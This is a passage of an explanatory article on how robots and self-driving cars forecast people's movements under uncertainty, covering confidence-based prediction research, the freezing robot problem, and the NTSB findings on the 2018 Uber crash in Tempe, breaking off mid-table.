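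With β = 1 added to the choices, and equal starting probabilities again, the robot is about 90% sure of the eastern goal after the same four steps. Most of that probability is on β = 1, meaning that the robot interprets the walker's path as a sloppy attempt to go east. This is wrong, but the forecast improves, because the probability of another south-east step rises to 18%. A longer list of β values can thus help the robot predict where she will be while making it more confident about a goal she doesn't have. That would matter if the robot used its belief for anything besides avoiding her, such as holding open the door it thinks she wants.

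### A cheaper version of the update

A joint belief is practical when there are a few dozen combinations of β and goal. Ten values of β and twenty goals already make 200, and some quantities a robot might estimate, such as the weights of a neural network, have too many possible values to list.

For those cases, Fisac and colleagues propose a shortcut in which the robot keeps a single running estimate of the goal, or of another unknown quantity, and treats it as correct while updating only its belief over β. Their quadcopter did this for walking speed, using an average of the person's recent speeds.

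In the example, if the running estimate is the eastern goal throughout, the probability of β = 10 after four steps is 0.7%, close to the 0.4% from the joint belief. The shortcut does worse when the person wants a listed goal other than the current estimate. Suppose the estimate is still the eastern goal when she takes her first step due north. The shortcut reduces the probability of β = 10 from 50% to 0.02%, because a step north is a very poor choice for someone heading east. The joint belief raises it to 78%, because she is walking exactly as someone who wants the northern goal would. The shortcut therefore makes the robot lose confidence in its model when it should only have corrected its estimate of the goal.

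Fisac and colleagues also suggest using a fall in confidence as a signal. If re-estimating everything continuously takes too much computation, the robot could wait to re-estimate until β drops.

### What the triangular walks showed

As with the spill, the researchers replayed the 16 triangular walks while a simulated quadcopter tried to cross the room. For each walk, the quadcopter estimated β in one run and used a fixed value in each of the other two. The smallest distance between quadcopter and walker was similar for all three methods, but the quadcopter reached its target several seconds sooner when it estimated β than when it used either fixed value.

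This trial showed a gain in efficiency but none in safety. Fisac and colleagues nevertheless conclude that inferring β "yields safer and more efficient robot trajectories" with both unseen hazards and unlisted goals. The evidence for greater safety comes only from the case of the spill, an unseen hazard.

They don't explain why the distances were similar. One reason may be that the measure records only the closest approach of the whole run. Two of the three legs led to listed goals, and if the closest approach came on one of those, the measure would not show how the quadcopter behaved on the third. Another possibility is that the fixed-β quadcopters took longer because they kept their distance, which would fit both results.

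The unlisted goal in this trial was also easy to anticipate, because people often go back to where they came from. A robot that added each person's starting point to its list would have had the right goal listed. A walker searching the floor for an earring would be a harder test, because that person has no single destination to list.

### Several people, several robots

*A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance* (Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to rooms with multiple people and robots. Its system, SCAFFOLD, keeps a separate joint belief over goal and β for each person and forecasts each person's movements as if the others were not there. Predicting everyone together would mean considering every combination of what they might do, and the number of combinations grows too quickly with the number of people for a robot to compute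 in flight.

To check a point on a path, the planner combines the separate forecasts. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the chances of hitting each person there, the chance of hitting at least one is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N)

The robots coordinate by rank. The first robot plans around the people and ignores the other robots. The second treats the first one's planned path as a moving obstacle, widened by the maximum distance the first robot could stray from it, and so on down the ranking. Each robot replans every 50 to 300 milliseconds. Ranking them avoids planning for all the robots at once, but they need a fast and reliable connection to share their plans.

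People react to each other, so the forecasts are wrong whenever two people meet. Bajcsy and colleagues rely on β to account for this. If a walker sidesteps another person, the robot's forecast of her path should spread out, as it does when she steps around a spill.

A test of this approach used two Crazyflie quadcopters and two volunteers who had to walk around each other to reach their goals. The forecasts became less certain as the two people met, and the quadcopters gave them more room. One quadcopter waited until a person had passed, then carried on.

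A larger test simulated five robots and ten pedestrians in a 25 m by 20 m area modelled on part of the Berkeley campus. Each pedestrian moved as though pulled toward her goal and pushed away from the robots and the other pedestrians. All five robots reached their goals in 98 seconds. Forecasting took about 0.15 seconds per person and planning about 0.23 seconds per robot.

Both tests were demonstrations in which Bajcsy and colleagues ran no competing method. Their idea that β will fall whenever interactions matter is a hypothesis. The simulated area was also nearly empty, with one pedestrian per 50 m².

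### Forecasts on a graphics processor

The SCAFFOLD forecasts covered the next two seconds and took a noticeable fraction of a second to compute. Lu and colleagues' program, which runs on a graphics processor, takes far less time. It keeps the joint belief, so each goal has its own probabilities for β. In their example of a grocery shop, a robot can therefore have a confident estimate of how a person would walk to the milk and an uncertain one of how she would walk to the bread.

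The headline figures, 125 forecasts a second and a 300-fold speed-up, come from a test with one person, ten goals, five values of β and 8,192 simulated walkers. The program took 0.008 seconds on a graphics processor to forecast ten steps ahead, compared with 2.49 seconds for a plain Python version on an ordinary processor. Compiling that version cut its time to 0.229 seconds, so the graphics processor is about 29 times faster when both versions are compiled. Without compilation, the program ran more slowly on the graphics processor than on the ordinary one.

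The researchers then had a wheeled robot patrol a room of 9.6 m by 5.4 m while people walked to randomly assigned goals. A camera fixed in the room tracked the people, and the robot did not know which goal each person had. They tested two planners:

| | Planner that searches for a whole route | Planner that adjusts the next few seconds |
|---|---|---|
| People forecast | 5 | 2 |
| Listed goals | 21 | 8 |
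| Forecasts per second | 11 | 45 |
| New plans per second | 10 | 30 |
| Robot's speed | 0.7 m/s on average | up to 1.1 m/s |

These speeds are several times those of the 2018 quadcopter. The goal set is still finite, and Lu and colleagues report no trial in which someone walked to a place missing from it. With a faster computer, the robot can detect sooner that its listed goals don't fit, but it can still choose only from those goals.

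The researchers report that the robot was at first too cautious around several people, because its forecasts covered most of the free floor. They fixed this by ruling out fast movements for anyone the camera saw standing still. They also reset the robot's belief about a person's goal to equal probabilities each time that person left a goal, so that it would not keep predicting the one they had just left.

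There were also near-misses, which the researchers attribute to tracking errors and to people moving in ways the model didn't describe. Two design choices may have contributed. When the route-searching planner found no clear path in the 0.1 seconds allowed, the robot kept following its previous path. The program also combined the forecasts for several people by taking the highest probability at each spot instead of using the formula in SCAFFOLD. If ten people move independently and each has a 0.9% chance of being at a spot, the chance that at least one of them is there is 8.6%, but the program's method gives 0.9%.

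### When every path looks unsafe

When one person is crossing a room, a quadcopter's loss of confidence in its predictions is a minor problem, because it can wait a moment or fly around them. In a crowd, the same loss of confidence can bring the robot to a halt.

In the eight-direction example with β at 0.05, every spot the walker could reach in two steps has a probability of at least 1.4%, so a planner with a 1% limit rejects them all. These spots lie within 2 m of her, in a circle with an area of 12.6 m². Five such circles would cover 63 m² if they didn't overlap, which is more than the 52 m² of the room in which Lu and colleagues tested their robot. This gives a rough idea of how quickly vague forecasts fill a room, but it doesn't reconstruct their forecasts, which used other values of β and a limit of 10%.

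The combined limit makes this problem worse when several people are nearby. With two people near a path, a 0.9% chance of hitting each adds up to 1.8%, so the planner rejects a point it would have accepted with either person alone. With ten people, the chance for each has to stay near 0.1%. People in crowds also constantly sidestep each other, so the robot is likely to lose confidence in many of its forecasts at once, when it has the least room to manoeuvre.

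Roboticists call the result the freezing robot problem. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) describes a planner that judges every way forward unsafe, so the robot stops or makes pointless manoeuvres even though a workable path usually exists. *Frozone* (2020), which presents a method for moderately dense crowds (up to one person per square metre), starts from the observation that a robot that halts or wavers may still end up in a collision. If the robot is standing inside a wide forecast of where someone might go, its planner will reject every option, including staying where it is.

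Better forecasts of each person would help, but not enough. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) reviews the argument that a robot could freeze even if it knew everyone's path exactly. In a tight crowd there may be no gap until somebody makes room, and people make room when they see the robot coming. A robot that doesn't expect this finds no way through, so it takes a long detour or stays put.

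On this view, the robot has to predict people's movements and plan its own path at the same time, allowing for how each affects the other. Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, built a forecast of this kind. It assumes that people cooperate to avoid collisions and may have any of several goals. *Move Beyond Trajectories* (2021) adds a limit on how much room people will make. It gives each person a range of positions she would accept, and the range narrows once she has moved well out of the way.

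Expecting cooperation is also risky, because a walker who is reading her phone may not step aside for the robot. Lu and colleagues often saw people adjust their walking to the robot, which supports modelling that adjustment but not relying on it every time.

Robots still freeze in recent simulations. In *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) simulated a robot in a 3 m by 3 m space with 11 to 21 pedestrians, 60 to 120 times as crowded as the SCAFFOLD simulation. One baseline was a geometric planner built on the assumption that everyone will do a share of the avoiding, and it was given every pedestrian's exact position and velocity. It reached its goal without a collision in 95% of runs with 11 pedestrians but only 75% with 21, and it spent more time at a standstill as the crowd grew.

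Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network that reached 96% and 86%, with the robot stationary less than 1% of the time. In training, they penalised the network when the robot came close to people, but reduced the penalty as more people crowded around it. When they kept the penalty the same at every density, the figure for 21 pedestrians was 80% instead of 86%. The simulated pedestrians all followed a fixed set of rules, so these percentages may not hold for real crowds.

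Relaxing a penalty in a crowd means accepting more risk when the robot can't avoid it. *Intent-Aware Pedestrian Prediction for Adaptive Crowd Navigation* (2020) applies a similar idea to prediction, adjusting the risk the robot takes according to its confidence in its forecasts. This would address a weakness of the 2018 planner, which kept its limit at 1% however uncertain the forecast was.

Other researchers measure the uncertainty instead of deriving it from β. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) puts an ellipse around each predicted position. Conformal prediction sets the size of such regions from how far earlier predictions missed. It works with any predictor, including one that has no list of goals, so an unlisted goal would matter only through the prediction errors it caused.

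### Switching to another model

A robot could also keep several models of people and switch between them. Sripathy, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning*, tried this with a simulated self-driving car that had three models of another driver. The simplest assumes that she will hold her speed and heading. The second assumes that she pursues her own objective and expects the car to hold its speed and heading. The third assumes that she responds as well as she can to whatever the car plans, so the car can account for its influence on her. Planning takes about twice as long with the second model as with the first, and about four times as long with the third.

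The car changes to a more expensive model when

estimated gain in reward > λ · extra computing time

Reward is the planner's score for how well the drive is going, and λ sets how much weight the designer gives to computing time. Calculating the gain exactly would mean planning with both models, which would use up the computing time the method is meant to save. The car instead estimates how its next action would change under the better model and how much reward that change would add. In an emergency there may be no time to move up one model at a time, so the car switches straight to the best model, but it comes back down one model at a time.

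One of the three test scenarios resembles the frozen robot problem. The car is trying to change lanes, but the gap is too small. If it assumes that the other driver won't react, it can't find a safe way to merge. Only the third model predicts that she will yield once the car starts to move across. The car that switches between models used the third model for the merge and one that needs less computation before and after.

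Across 30 starting positions in each scenario, switching earned rewards close to the best model's and used much less computation. Cars that switched late to save computing time did noticeably worse in the scenarios that depended on influencing the other driver. The tests used a simulated driver whose preferences came from recordings of one person. The researchers also had to choose a separate λ for each scenario, from 0.01 to 5, because the rewards had different scales.

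Sripathy and colleagues set out to save computing time and did not test unlisted goals. Their method assumes that a model requiring more computation gives better results on average. With an unlisted goal, the opposite may be true, because the two elaborate models rely on having the person's actual goal and the simplest does not use a goal. In the example above, the simplest model would have predicted every south-east step after the first.

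Suppose the robot in that example has a third hypothesis besides β = 10 and β = 0.05, that the walker repeats her last step with a probability of 90%. The robot considers the three equally likely at first, and under the new hypothesis every first step is equally likely. After four steps south-east, the new hypothesis has a probability of 99.7%, and the robot gives a fifth such step a probability of about 90%, up from 12.5%. Older tracking methods, which Sripathy and colleagues contrast with their own, already combine models in a similar way to improve accuracy.

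Because the repeated-step model only extrapolates, it doesn't account for walls or predict where she will stop. For a few steps, though, it would let the robot stay out of her path and use the rest of the room.

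## A pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The vehicle, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had converted, was heading north at about 45 mph. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise, but the software was driving, and its bad forecasts contributed to her death.

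The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning blame, published two documents that show the software's predictions almost moment by moment. The *Vehicle Automation Report* gives the prediction rules and the recorded data. The final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), adds the analysis and the official cause.

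### How the software assigned goals

The SUV detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, a scanner that measures distance with laser light. The software then put each object into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist, or "other" for anything it could not identify. The class largely determined which goal the software assigned, as the rules in the *Vehicle Automation Report* show:

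| Class | Goal | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle or bicycle in a travel lane | Follow the lane in the direction of traffic | Based on the goal and on earlier positions |
| Pedestrian away from a crosswalk | None | Possibly based on observed velocity, if the software kept classifying the person as a pedestrian |
| Other | None | Stays where it is |

The software ignored an "other" object as a possible obstacle unless it was already directly in the SUV's path.

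If an object kept the same class, the software used the goal and the object's tracking history (its previously detected positions) to generate several possible paths. When the class changed, the software stopped using that history and treated the object as new. The NTSB describes this as part of the design but gives no engineering reason for it. One possible reason is that a change of class can mean the sensors have confused two objects, so the old positions may belong to something else. But if the object is the same, a new class doesn't change its earlier positions.

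### From first detection to impact

Herzberg was walking east from the central median. She had to cross two left-turn lanes and the left through lane before she reached the right through lane, where the SUV was. Both NTSB documents give the same sequence of classifications and predictions:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
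| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later entries) | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between staying still and following the left through lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the SUV's lane |
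| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its path |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its path |

(The text of the *Vehicle Automation Report* gives "other" as the first classification, but its own table and the final report both give "vehicle".)

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software always predicted that Herzberg would stay out of the SUV's lane, either by standing still or by turning to travel along the road with the traffic. It never predicted that she would keep walking across.

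At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian on the right. This would have worked for a stationary object, but she was walking to the right. Within 0.3 seconds the manoeuvre was no longer possible, and the software classified the situation as an emergency. The SUV had already slowed slightly, but only for a right turn at the next junction.

The recorded data don't match the stated rules exactly. The *Vehicle Automation Report* says that when the software newly classifies an object in a travel lane as a bicycle, it assigns the object the goal of following the lane. That happened 1.2 seconds before impact, but at 2.6 seconds the software initially predicted that the newly classified bicycle would stay still. The final report says only that such an object "could be assigned" the goal. Both documents say that path prediction depended on many factors they don't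 describe, so the rules are a simplified account of the software.

A rough calculation suggests that the discarded positions could have been used to predict when Herzberg would enter the SUV's lane. She was about 3 m from the median kerb when the radar first detected her. At 3.9 seconds before impact, she had just entered the left through lane, which began about 6 m from the kerb, judging by the lane widths at the crash site. She had therefore covered about 3 m in 1.7 seconds, or nearly 1.8 m/s. At that speed she would cross the 4.1 m-wide left lane in about 2.4 seconds and enter the SUV's lane about 1.5 seconds before impact, which is when the software detected her partly in it.

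So 3.9 seconds before impact, when the SUV was about 74 m away, the software would have predicted the collision if it had assumed that she would keep her speed and heading. The software normally limited braking to 7 m/s² and also limited how abruptly braking could build up, but within those limits the SUV could stop from 45 mph in about 42 m. A correct forecast would therefore have left room to stop until roughly two seconds before impact. This calculation relies on hindsight that she kept walking steadily, and it assumes that the software could have linked the radar and lidar detections to the same person.

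### How far this was an unlisted goal

The software had no class of object whose goal was to cross the road away from a crosswalk. The clearest sign that this mattered comes between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before impact, when the software consistently classified Herzberg as a bicycle and so no longer discarded her tracking history. She moved about 1.8 m sideways across the lane, but the software kept predicting that she would travel along it. Her movement was poor evidence for that goal, but the software's set of goals was closed, and none of the others fitted better.

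The NTSB gives three reasons why the software could not predict her path: it never classified her as a pedestrian, it discarded her history whenever her class changed, and it could not assign a goal of crossing midblock. The first two would have caused trouble even if that goal had been available. If only pedestrians could have been assigned it, it would not have applied to an object classified as a vehicle, a bicycle or unknown.

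The software might also have predicted that she would cross, even without identifying her goal, if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian. Its rules allowed it to extrapolate from the velocity of a pedestrian outside a crosswalk as long as it kept recognising her as one.

Both NTSB documents say at one point that the software never classified her as a pedestrian because she was away from a crosswalk. Neither explains how the absence of a crosswalk would have prevented that classification, and the final report's later analysis treats classification and goals as separate limitations. It is safer to say that the missing goal helped cause the wrong forecasts than that it caused the wrong classifications.

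The software also differed from the robots in the earlier cases. NTSB describes hand-written rules that linked classes to goals, and nothing in its description indicates that Uber used the noisily rational model. The crash therefore does not test that model's formula or the estimation of β. It does suggest that a robot estimating β would need to keep its record of how someone has departed from its forecasts, even when it reclassifies that person. Without that record, it could not lower its confidence in the forecasts.

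Crossing midblock would also have been much easier to list as a goal than the destination of someone searching the floor for an earring. Uber knew that people crossed this way, but its software did not include the goal. The company's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they had met pedestrians crossing midblock, and Uber trained them for it on a closed course with motorised dummies. At the crash site, the median had brick paving that looked like a path, although signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk 380 feet to the north.

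### The delay before braking and the distracted operator

The wrong forecast did not have to lead to a death. When the software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it held back braking for one second by design. Uber had introduced this delay, which it called "action suppression", because false alarms could otherwise make the vehicle brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

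After the pause, the system would brake up to its limit only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the vehicle gradually, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe. In Tempe, it sounded the alert and began to slow the vehicle 0.2 seconds before impact. The final report concludes that ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable made testing on public roads more dangerous.

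Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its system active. The SUV avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the automatic braking started only 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact. The SUV often didn't need to stop, because slowing down gave her time to get out of the way.

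Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed the car's sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Both results suggest that the SUV could have responded usefully even after its long-range forecast had failed.

The operator was the remaining safeguard. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and spent 34% of the time the SUV was moving on public roads looking down towards the centre console. She looked down again about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash.

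Uber's practices made such inattention more likely to go unnoticed. About five months before the crash, it had reduced the number of operators in each vehicle from two to one. Supervisors rarely reviewed video from the cameras facing the operators, and the company had no safety division or dedicated safety manager.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the vehicle operator's failure to "monitor the driving environment" and the automated system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, all resulting from an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing.

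The NTSB named path prediction in a separate finding rather than in that statement. It found that Uber had not adequately managed the known risk that its software would fail in ways like this. The NTSB expected a system still under development to make mistakes, so it put more weight on what Uber had done to stop those mistakes from hurting anyone.

### What Uber changed

Uber suspended testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed it in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then the company had changed both prediction rules, so that the software could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing midblock and kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object.

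Uber also removed the one-second pause, allowed emergency braking even when it could only make a crash less severe, and kept Volvo's systems active. It put a second operator back in each vehicle and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds.

Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software to estimate what difference the technical changes would have made. According to the *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company said the new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 m away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It also predicted that she would cross into the SUV's path and began braking more than four seconds before that impact.

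Uber ran this simulation itself, on a single crash whose details its engineers already knew. The new version also contained other changes, and it classified the pedestrian correctly where the old one had failed. The simulation therefore can't be used to tell how much the added goal contributed. Uber would have had to rerun the crash with only the goal added, then with only the history rule changed. The NTSB reports no such comparison.

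### A robotaxi that expected a car to pull out

A more recent crash involved a wrong prediction about a driver. On 8 April 2025, an unoccupied robotaxi run by Zoox, a subsidiary of Amazon, collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. Nobody was hurt. According to Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, the robotaxi slowed and steered right because it predicted that the car would keep moving forward. The driver instead stopped to let the robotaxi pass.

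Zoox attributed the crash to prediction. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), a recall notice Zoox filed with the US road safety regulator, says that its vehicles could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" when a car crept out of a driveway and then stopped. The vehicles might plan a path based on that prediction and be unable to respond in time when it proved wrong. Zoox found through simulation and analysis that this would happen only above 40 mph.

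The company recalled the software on 270 vehicles and had updated all of those on public roads by 17 April, nine days after the crash. It tested the update in simulation and on vehicles with safety drivers, but didn't explain in the recall notice how the new software predicts differently.

It is also unclear whether the driver's goal was missing from the software's list. The driver may well have wanted to pull out, as the robotaxi predicted, but only after the robotaxi had passed, in which case the software would have identified the goal correctly but misjudged the timing. The software may also have included the possibility that the car would stop, but given it too low a probability. Either way, the robotaxi acted on one forecast when the car creeping forward could still have either pulled out or stopped.

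Two other recent cases involve people outside vehicles, but neither has been traced to prediction. A second Zoox recall, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), concerned vehicles that could start moving after losing track of a person lying right beside them, which is a failure of detection. In January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The collision was still under investigation that June, when Motor1 published *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026). According to Waymo's account in that article, the car detected the child immediately and braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact.

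## A driver who runs a stop sign against a learned prediction

Uber's engineers had to list the goals each kind of road user could have, and they left out crossing the road outside a crosswalk. A neural network can instead learn from recordings of traffic how drivers respond to lanes, traffic lights and each other. But it learns most about behaviour that is common in the recordings, and its forecasts of rare behaviour can be just as confidently wrong as Uber's were.

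In *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, Kensuke Nakamura and Somil Bansal simulate a robot car approaching an intersection at 21 m/s (about 47 mph) with the right of way. Several cars are waiting at a stop sign, and one pulls out while the others stay where they are.

The robot car predicted the other driver's actions with Trajectron++, a neural network published in 2020. The network takes a map of the lanes and the recent movements of nearby vehicles, and outputs a probability distribution over a driver's steering and acceleration for the next few seconds. The cars near the other driver were stationary, and cars waiting together often stay stopped, so the network predicted that this driver would wait too.

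The robot car kept a constant speed and braked only if its path over the next three seconds crossed somewhere the other car might be. When it relied on the network's forecasts alone, it detected the danger 5.83 m before its stop line. It needed about 22 m to stop, even at the maximum braking of 10 m/s², so it entered the intersection and the two cars collided.

When the robot car also tracked its confidence in the network, it detected the danger 47.8 m before the line and stopped in time, braking at a moderate 4.61 m/s². (A figure caption in the paper gives 37.3 m, but 47.8 m is the distance that fits the stated braking.)

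In the paper's other scenario, a driver starts a U-turn from rest in the rightmost lane as the robot car approaches, again at 21 m/s. The network predicted that she would stay still or move off slowly. Without confidence tracking, the robot car detected the danger 10.49 m from the line, braked as hard as it could and still hit her in the middle of the intersection. With tracking, it detected the danger at 52.46 m and stopped safely, braking at 4.2 m/s². In both scenarios, confidence tracking let the car detect the danger about two seconds earlier.

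### Tracking confidence in a network

The original method for estimating β relied on a goal and a measure of how well each action served it. Trajectron++ supplies neither, so Nakamura and Bansal redefined β as a number that widens or narrows the network's own forecast:

predicted action ~ N(μ, Σ/β)

Here N is a normal distribution, μ is the steering and acceleration the network predicts as most likely, and Σ describes the spread around them. At β = 1 the robot uses the forecast unchanged. At β = 0.03, the lowest value allowed, the standard deviation is about 5.8 times as large as in the original forecast.

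The car initially assigns each of these two values a probability of 50% and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule after every observed action. It then sets β to the average of the two values, weighted by their probabilities, so β can take any value between 0.03 and 1.

Suppose, for illustration, that the network predicts zero acceleration for a waiting car, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², and the car pulls away at 2 m/s². That action is about 400 times more likely at β = 0.03 than at β = 1, so a single observation lowers the working value of β to 0.032. Recovery is slower because an action that matches the forecast exactly shifts the odds towards β = 1 by a factor of only 5.8. It takes four such actions to make β = 1 the more probable value again.

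This explains why, when the researchers varied the lowest value of β, confidence fell equally sharply in every case but took longer to return when that value was higher. If the lowest value in the example is 0.075, each accurate forecast shifts the odds by a factor of only 3.7, and recovery takes five observations instead of four.

Lowering β widens the forecast but leaves it centred on the action to which the network assigns the highest probability. If the network's prediction is badly wrong but highly confident, even the widened forecast may give little probability to what the driver is doing.

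### Looking up where the other car could go

The robot car turns this forecast of actions into places to avoid by computing a forward reachable set, which contains every state the other car could reach within three seconds if its steering and acceleration stay within stated limits. A stationary car that can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² could be up to 9 m ahead after three seconds. At 10 m/s², the most the researchers allowed, it could be up to 45 m ahead.

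The limits come from the widened forecast. For steering and for acceleration, the car keeps a range around the most likely value that contains 7.5% of the probability. With a wider range, the reachable set would soon cover much of the intersection, because it allows the driver to hold the most extreme permitted action for the full three seconds. The researchers chose 7.5% because it gave sets similar to those that Trajectron++'s developers had obtained by random sampling.

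In the example above, the range is only 0.05 m/s² either side of zero at full confidence and 0.27 m/s² at the lowest confidence, so it never includes the driver's actual 2 m/s². The set's guarantee therefore holds only for drivers who stay within its limits, and a driver who departs from the network's prediction may exceed them. The car partly compensates by getting a new forecast after each observation.

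Calculating a reachable set means solving a Hamilton–Jacobi equation, which describes how the set's boundary spreads outwards. At each point, the boundary moves as fast as the most extreme permitted action would carry the car. Standard programs solve the equation on a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of variables, so they can usually handle only about six. The calculation is too slow to repeat every time β changes.

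Nakamura and Bansal instead solved the equation once, in advance, for a whole family of sets. They treated the other car's starting speed and action limits as extra variables, which made the problem 14-dimensional, and trained a second neural network to approximate the solution, using a tool called DeepReach. While driving, the robot car calculates the action limits from the current forecast and β, and looks up the matching set. Checking for a collision took 0.0037 seconds on average.

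The researchers used the same trained network in both scenarios, but two scenarios are little evidence for the method as a whole. They picked these two from a collection of 1,000 recorded scenes because they showed rare behaviour that the predictor was likely to handle badly. They also tuned the lowest β by hand on the same two scenes. They did not measure how often the car would brake unnecessarily in ordinary traffic, which matters because a car that braked at every small surprise would also avoid these crashes.

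Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving*, provide some evidence on false alarms. Their program makes several versions of a learned forecast, some more spread out than others, and shifts weight between them according to how accurate recent predictions were. The test used 100 recorded highway trajectories of cars staying in lane and 100 of cars changing lanes. Using five versions instead of one raised the accuracy of positions predicted two seconds ahead from 45% to 53% for cars staying in lane, and from 30% to 39% for cars changing lanes.

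In another simulation, one car cut in front of another. About 2.6 seconds before a crash in one run, the program with five versions estimated the risk at nearly 20%, compared with 10% for the single forecast. In a run where the cars narrowly missed each other, its estimate peaked at 3%, below the 5% alarm threshold, while the single forecast reached 16% and would have raised a false alarm. Tracking accuracy therefore improved the warning in both runs, although the comparison rests on one near miss and on drivers who followed fixed equations.

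### Keeping every action that is likely enough

A robot can also protect itself against a wrong model by relying less on the model's exact probabilities. Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019) proposed a predictor that does this in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*. It discards actions whose probability falls below a threshold and treats the rest as equally possible. The robot then avoids every place the person could reach through the remaining actions.

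The eight-direction example shows how this differs from Bayesian prediction. Suppose the model lists two goals for a walker, 10 m east and 10 m north, but she is heading for a spot midway between them, and β is fixed at 10. Under either goal, her first step north-east has a probability of 3.8%. The probability falls to 2.1% for the second step and 1.03% for the third, because each step leaves both goals further off to the side. A Bayesian forecast multiplies these probabilities, so two such steps get about 0.08% and three about 0.0008%. A planner with a 1% limit would therefore accept a path through the spot she is heading for.

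The reachability predictor compares the probability of each step with its threshold separately. With a threshold of 1%, it allows all three steps, so the robot stays off the first 3 m of her route. It rules out steps due south or west, which a worst-case predictor would have to allow. It also updates the belief along each possible path. After a possible step east, it assigns almost all the probability to the eastern goal, so it no longer allows a step due north.

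The predictor depends less on exact probabilities, but the choice of threshold still matters. A 1% threshold discards a fourth step north-east, which has a probability of about 0.5%, and a 4% threshold would discard even the first step and miss her route entirely. The predictor also no longer gives the planner a probability for each place, so the planner cannot choose the less risky of two paths that both cross the set.

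Bansal and colleagues simulated a similar situation, though they modelled the person's heading as a normal distribution centred on the direction of each goal, with a standard deviation of 45 degrees. The person walked straight between the two listed goals. The robot using Bayesian prediction collided with the person because it assigned too little probability to the space straight ahead of the person, while the robot using the reachability predictor passed safely. Avoiding the full worst-case set would also have been safe, but that set covered so much more floor that avoiding it would have slowed the robot.

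They repeated the demonstration with a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, and a real participant. They don't report how many trials they ran or how often each method failed, so the study shows that the predictor can help when a person has an unlisted goal, but not how reliably.

The researchers also state that the reachable set is sure to be large enough if every action that is likely given the person's true goal also counts as likely under the robot's current belief. A goal midway between two listed ones can meet this condition. A driver pulling past a stop sign may not, because the network's forecast can give her action a probability below any useful threshold. To deal with this, Nakamura and Bansal's method widens the forecast before setting the limits.

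### How long a wrong belief can last

All of these methods need time to respond, and at 21 m/s a car travels 10.5 m during each half-second of delay. Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, calculated how much time a robot may need to correct its model of a person.

They treated the robot's belief as something the person steers. Each action moves the belief by a known amount, so a program can work backwards from the desired belief to find the actions that lead to it soonest or latest. The robot reaches that belief soonest if the person makes her intentions as clear as possible, and latest if she hides them for as long as she can while taking only actions that are reasonably likely given her goal.

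Contingency planning is one use of the latest time. Suppose a robot car is turning left at an intersection, and an oncoming driver may go straight or turn. The robot first follows a path that is safe in both cases. At a chosen moment, the branching time, it commits to a path that is safe only for the case it then rates as likely. If it commits too early, it may still be unclear whether the driver will turn.

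The researchers compared three planners in simulation. One guarded against both cases throughout, one branched after 0.33 seconds, and one branched at the calculated latest time for reaching 90% certainty. The table gives averages over several starting speeds and both of the driver's possible goals, and a negative gap means a collision.

| Planner | Starting belief | Distance left to robot's goal (m) | Smallest gap between cars (m) |
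|---|---|---|---|
| Guards against both cases | Not used | 6.88 | 0.73 |
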